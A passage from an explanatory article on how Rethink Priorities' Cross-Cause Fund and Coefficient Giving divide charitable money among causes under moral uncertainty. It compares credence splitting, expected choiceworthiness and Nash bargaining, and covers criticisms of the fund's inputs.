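GiveWell's score barely changes because its possible results lie close together, and under the sceptical worldview it gets the whole $10 million.

The AI fund's two scores imply that its most optimistic outcomes are worth roughly 28 × 10³⁰, more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's. But its other outcomes average a loss of about 27 × 10³⁰, compared with 0.5 × 10³⁰ for Sentinel Bio. In this model, AI safety work ranks below pandemic work because it might do far more harm, even though it might also do more good. Yudkowsky's worry that safety work may not help on balance therefore matters more to this ranking than the size of the risk from AI.

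A small chance of disaster can make an average negative even if the most likely result is no effect, so the negative scores don't show that the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful, which is how Rethink Priorities explains them. The sceptical rule is also lopsided. Tail discounting, which ignores both the best and the worst extremes, would remove some of the harm too and might not give the AI fund a negative score.

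In the reference case, the AI safety programme makes a difference only one time in 10,000. Its entire benefit therefore lies above the 99.9th percentile, so the programme would be worth nothing under the sceptical rule.

### Combining worldviews

The simplest compromise is to split the budget by credence. A donor with 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one would give $8 million of a $10 million budget to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

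Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. The donor multiplies each fund's score under each worldview by their credence in that worldview, adds up the results and gives to the fund with the highest total, as in the table's last column. Sentinel Bio then gets all $10 million, although the donor is 80% confident in a worldview on which its work does harm.

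The far-future scores are so large that they decide the result even at low credence. On these figures, 5% credence in the risk-neutral worldview is enough for Sentinel Bio to beat GiveWell. If the sceptical worldview ignored the far future altogether, a credence of one in a trillion trillion would be enough. This resembles the problem of fanaticism, except that an improbable moral view dominates the decision instead of an improbable outcome. Extreme scores can also count against a cause, as with the AI fund, which beats GiveWell only if the donor is more than 96% confident in the risk-neutral worldview.

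Averaging also requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can determine the answer. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, described this problem in 2018. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and because billions of chickens live in cages, most of the budget probably goes to their welfare. If the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and the whole budget goes to humans. Open Philanthropy found the first calculation more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

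Bargaining methods do not need a common unit. Nash bargaining measures how much each worldview gains from a proposed split, raises each gain to the power of the credence in that worldview, and picks the split with the largest product. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by 10³⁰ multiplies every product by the same factor, so the chosen split stays the same. If two worldviews each value only their own favourite fund, Nash bargaining divides resources in proportion to credence.

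Bargaining can do better than splitting when one cause is valuable on both worldviews. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to two worldviews, and on each one, money spent on pandemic preparedness does 70% as much good as money spent on that worldview's top cause. Splitting the budget evenly between the two top causes achieves half of the possible value on each worldview. Spending it all on pandemic preparedness achieves 70% on each, so that is the Nash bargaining solution.

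The result also depends on what would happen without a deal. If nobody could spend anything, a negotiator for the sceptical worldview would veto any grant to Sentinel Bio, since the grant would be an enormous harm under that worldview. If each side could spend its own share, the negotiator for the far future would keep the 20%.

A moral parliament is a similar idea, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates negotiate a budget. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, as it stood in November 2026, uses the parliament to explain why the fund favours bargaining. It warns that a majority vote, or following one favourite theory, could let a single extreme view take over the budget. In the 80/20 case, following the favourite theory would give GiveWell everything.

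At launch, the fund calculated a separate split with each of nine methods and averaged the results, weighted by its confidence in each method. This limits the influence of an extreme worldview. If expected choiceworthiness had a tenth of the weight, a worldview with astronomical scores could determine how that tenth of the budget was spent, but not the rest. Someone still has to choose the weights, so averaging moves the uncertainty from moral theories to methods without removing it.

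The published scenarios with more money or more worldviews all split by credence:

| Budget | Credences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 70% risk-neutral, 30% sceptical | Pandemics 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |
| $100 million | 45% risk-neutral, 40% sceptical and concerned with animals, 15% sceptical and concerned only with humans | Animal welfare 40%, pandemics 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

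The AI fund receives nothing in any of the published scenarios. They are illustrations, however, and the Cross-Cause Fund itself combines many more worldviews.

### What the fund does with the money

The launch split, which Rethink Priorities last revised on 18 May 2026, was based on an assumed budget of $200 million. Commenters that month said it gave 46% to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which supports neglected farmed and wild animals. The other 54% went to global health and catastrophic risks. The first payout, of more than $700,000, followed the fund's recommended split.

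The launch split drew on 14 worldviews. Five of them, with 30% of the credence in total, gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away, on the grounds that nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad. Rethink Priorities gives three reasons why animal welfare does so well. Most beings that can plausibly suffer are animals, some campaigns help huge numbers of them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animal welfare doesn't receive all the money, partly because its funds run out of excellent opportunities sooner than global health funds do.

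The same answers explain why AI doesn't get all the money either. Many AI projects are speculative, malaria nets help people who are suffering now, and even slight aversion to risk favours a mixture. But aversion to risk can't explain why the risk-neutral worldview favours Sentinel Bio. That depends on how the model divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and on how far it assumes funding can reduce each risk. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page says that, for this reason, the split among catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest.

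The launch model also reduced the score of every fund outside AI by 40%, because AI might kill everyone or make other charitable work pointless. Marcus Davis, the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, said in the launch discussion that this figure did not come from a rigorous model. Davis had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with personal judgment.

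Rethink Priorities found that raising the discount from 40% to 90%, as someone who expects AI to transform the world soon might do, made little difference to animal welfare, gave AI only a little more and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applies to pandemics and nuclear war. The scenario scores help explain this. A 90% cut lowers Sentinel Bio's risk-neutral score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still just above the AI fund's 1.1 × 10³⁰. Under the sceptical worldview, a tenth of GiveWell's score is still higher than the AI fund's score, which is negative.

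By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had revised the method in several ways:

- It replaced the single AI discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective, and it models extinction separately.
- It cut the number of methods for combining worldviews from nine to six.
- It separated doubts about whether long-term effects last from doubts about whether they are good.
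- It separated years of life saved from years lived by people born later.

The last change lets a donor with a strict person-affecting view count the first kind of year and ignore the second. The launch model could only approximate this by giving less weight to later periods, which also gave less weight to benefits that living children would receive late in their lives. The launch figures and those in the scenarios come from the earlier versions of the model.

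### Objections to the numbers

Many of the inputs have no agreed value. Rethink Priorities says that starting the sceptical discount at the top 2.5% of outcomes is a judgment call, and that another threshold would give different results. It also says that nobody knows how much credence each moral theory deserves, and that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among causes can shift large parts of the budget. It assumes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk falls. Thorstad objects that dangers may recur every century, which would shrink the far-future scores. Rethink Priorities says it would like to add other patterns of risk.

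One commenter thought the launch model's 60% credence in consequentialism, the view that only results matter, was far too high. The model also represents the alternatives poorly because it must give every option a single number. A contractualist instead compares individual claims, and a constraint against endangering people without their consent rules acts out rather than scoring them. Rethink Priorities therefore describes its non-consequentialist worldviews as approximations of what such theories would recommend, not as models of the reasoning behind them. Someone who accepts the consent constraint could agree with the fund's payments for malaria nets but reject its method.

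The quiz offers few options for people who think animals matter very slightly. At launch, its lowest setting above zero valued a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. One commenter thought a value of about a millionth, in proportion to neuron count, was also reasonable. The team pointed out that the tool's advanced mode accepts any value. But another user found that mode hard to follow without specialist knowledge, and was unsure what the quiz's settings for AI and risk meant.

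Nick Laing, another commenter, worried that the researchers might be biased. Laing used the AI model Claude to review their published work and concluded that half of them had advocated for animals and that none had a special interest in global health. The team's model depends on hundreds of subjective choices, so their sympathies could unintentionally affect the result. Davis replied that no organisation in the effective altruism movement is unbiased on these questions, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions. Davis added that the project's leader began in global health research, that those listed were not the main contributors, and that critics should point to particular inputs they think are wrong.

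Publishing the assumptions is a good answer for readers with the time and skill to check them, but it does less for ordinary donors, who would use the fund because they can't. Laing also noted that hardly anyone else does this kind of work, so there is no rival model to compare it with. Davis agreed that there should be others.

Critics can also object that a split to the nearest percent suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Rethink Priorities accepts that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible, but replies that a fund has to send each dollar somewhere.

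### Diversifying without a formula

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, faces the same problem with far more money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025. The organisation practises worldview diversification, putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for splitting money among worldviews relies partly on diminishing returns. It guessed that in causes such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. If there are ten worldviews, a tenth of the money might do 5 units of good when spent on the best one's causes and 1 unit when spent on any other's. Spending a tenth on each would then produce 5 + 9 = 14 units, while spending it all on the best would produce only 10.

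With these figures, spreading the money is better as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the others. In the reference case, AI safety work is four times as good as aid if only living people count, which would favour spreading. If future lives count too, it is 50,000 times as good, and the argument for spreading fails. Open Philanthropy accepts that diminishing returns can't outweigh a difference of several orders of magnitude.

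People with different values who don't yet know which of them will control a large fortune might agree that whoever gets it will spend some on everyone's causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. The winner would lose at most half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, while everyone else would gain a great deal. A donor who is unsure between those values could divide their money the same way. This argument assumes that returns diminish in the winner's favourite cause, and that the donor should treat their own uncertainty like a disagreement between people.

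In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected to put at least 50% into buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10% into straightforward charity, which then meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also wanted to allow deals between worldviews. In one example, campaigns for hens do the equivalent of improving five years of human life per dollar, if a hen counts for 0.5% of a human. Someone then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two years of human life per dollar, a thousand times as much as GiveWell's usual charities. A funder using a single ranking would reject the treatment because the hen campaigns still score higher. Open Philanthropy thought funders should take such an opportunity, since it is extraordinary by one plausible standard and gives up only a little by the other.

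Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, which concern global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals. It argues that these worldviews may disagree about what kind of thing matters, in which case no common scale exists. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money mostly by how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. In 2026 it announced a $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations and said it was urgently scaling up its work on AI and biosecurity.

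The Cross-Cause Fund's method is easier to criticise, because anyone can change a number and see how the result changes. Coefficient Giving's method relies less on numbers that nobody can justify, but outsiders can't tell how a different judgment about AI would change its budget.

Small donors have less reason to diversify than large ones. Open Philanthropy wrote that worldview diversification doesn't make sense for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, because gifts of that size don't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause. Rethink Priorities answers a similar point by treating each gift to its fund as part of a "megadonor" budget. But the fund's first payout was less than 0.4% of the $200 million its model assumes, so diminishing returns alone give little reason to spread that payout across causes. A small donor who wants to divide money between AI safety and other causes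 therefore needs to justify the split mainly by moral uncertainty, using a method that doesn't let one worldview decide everything.
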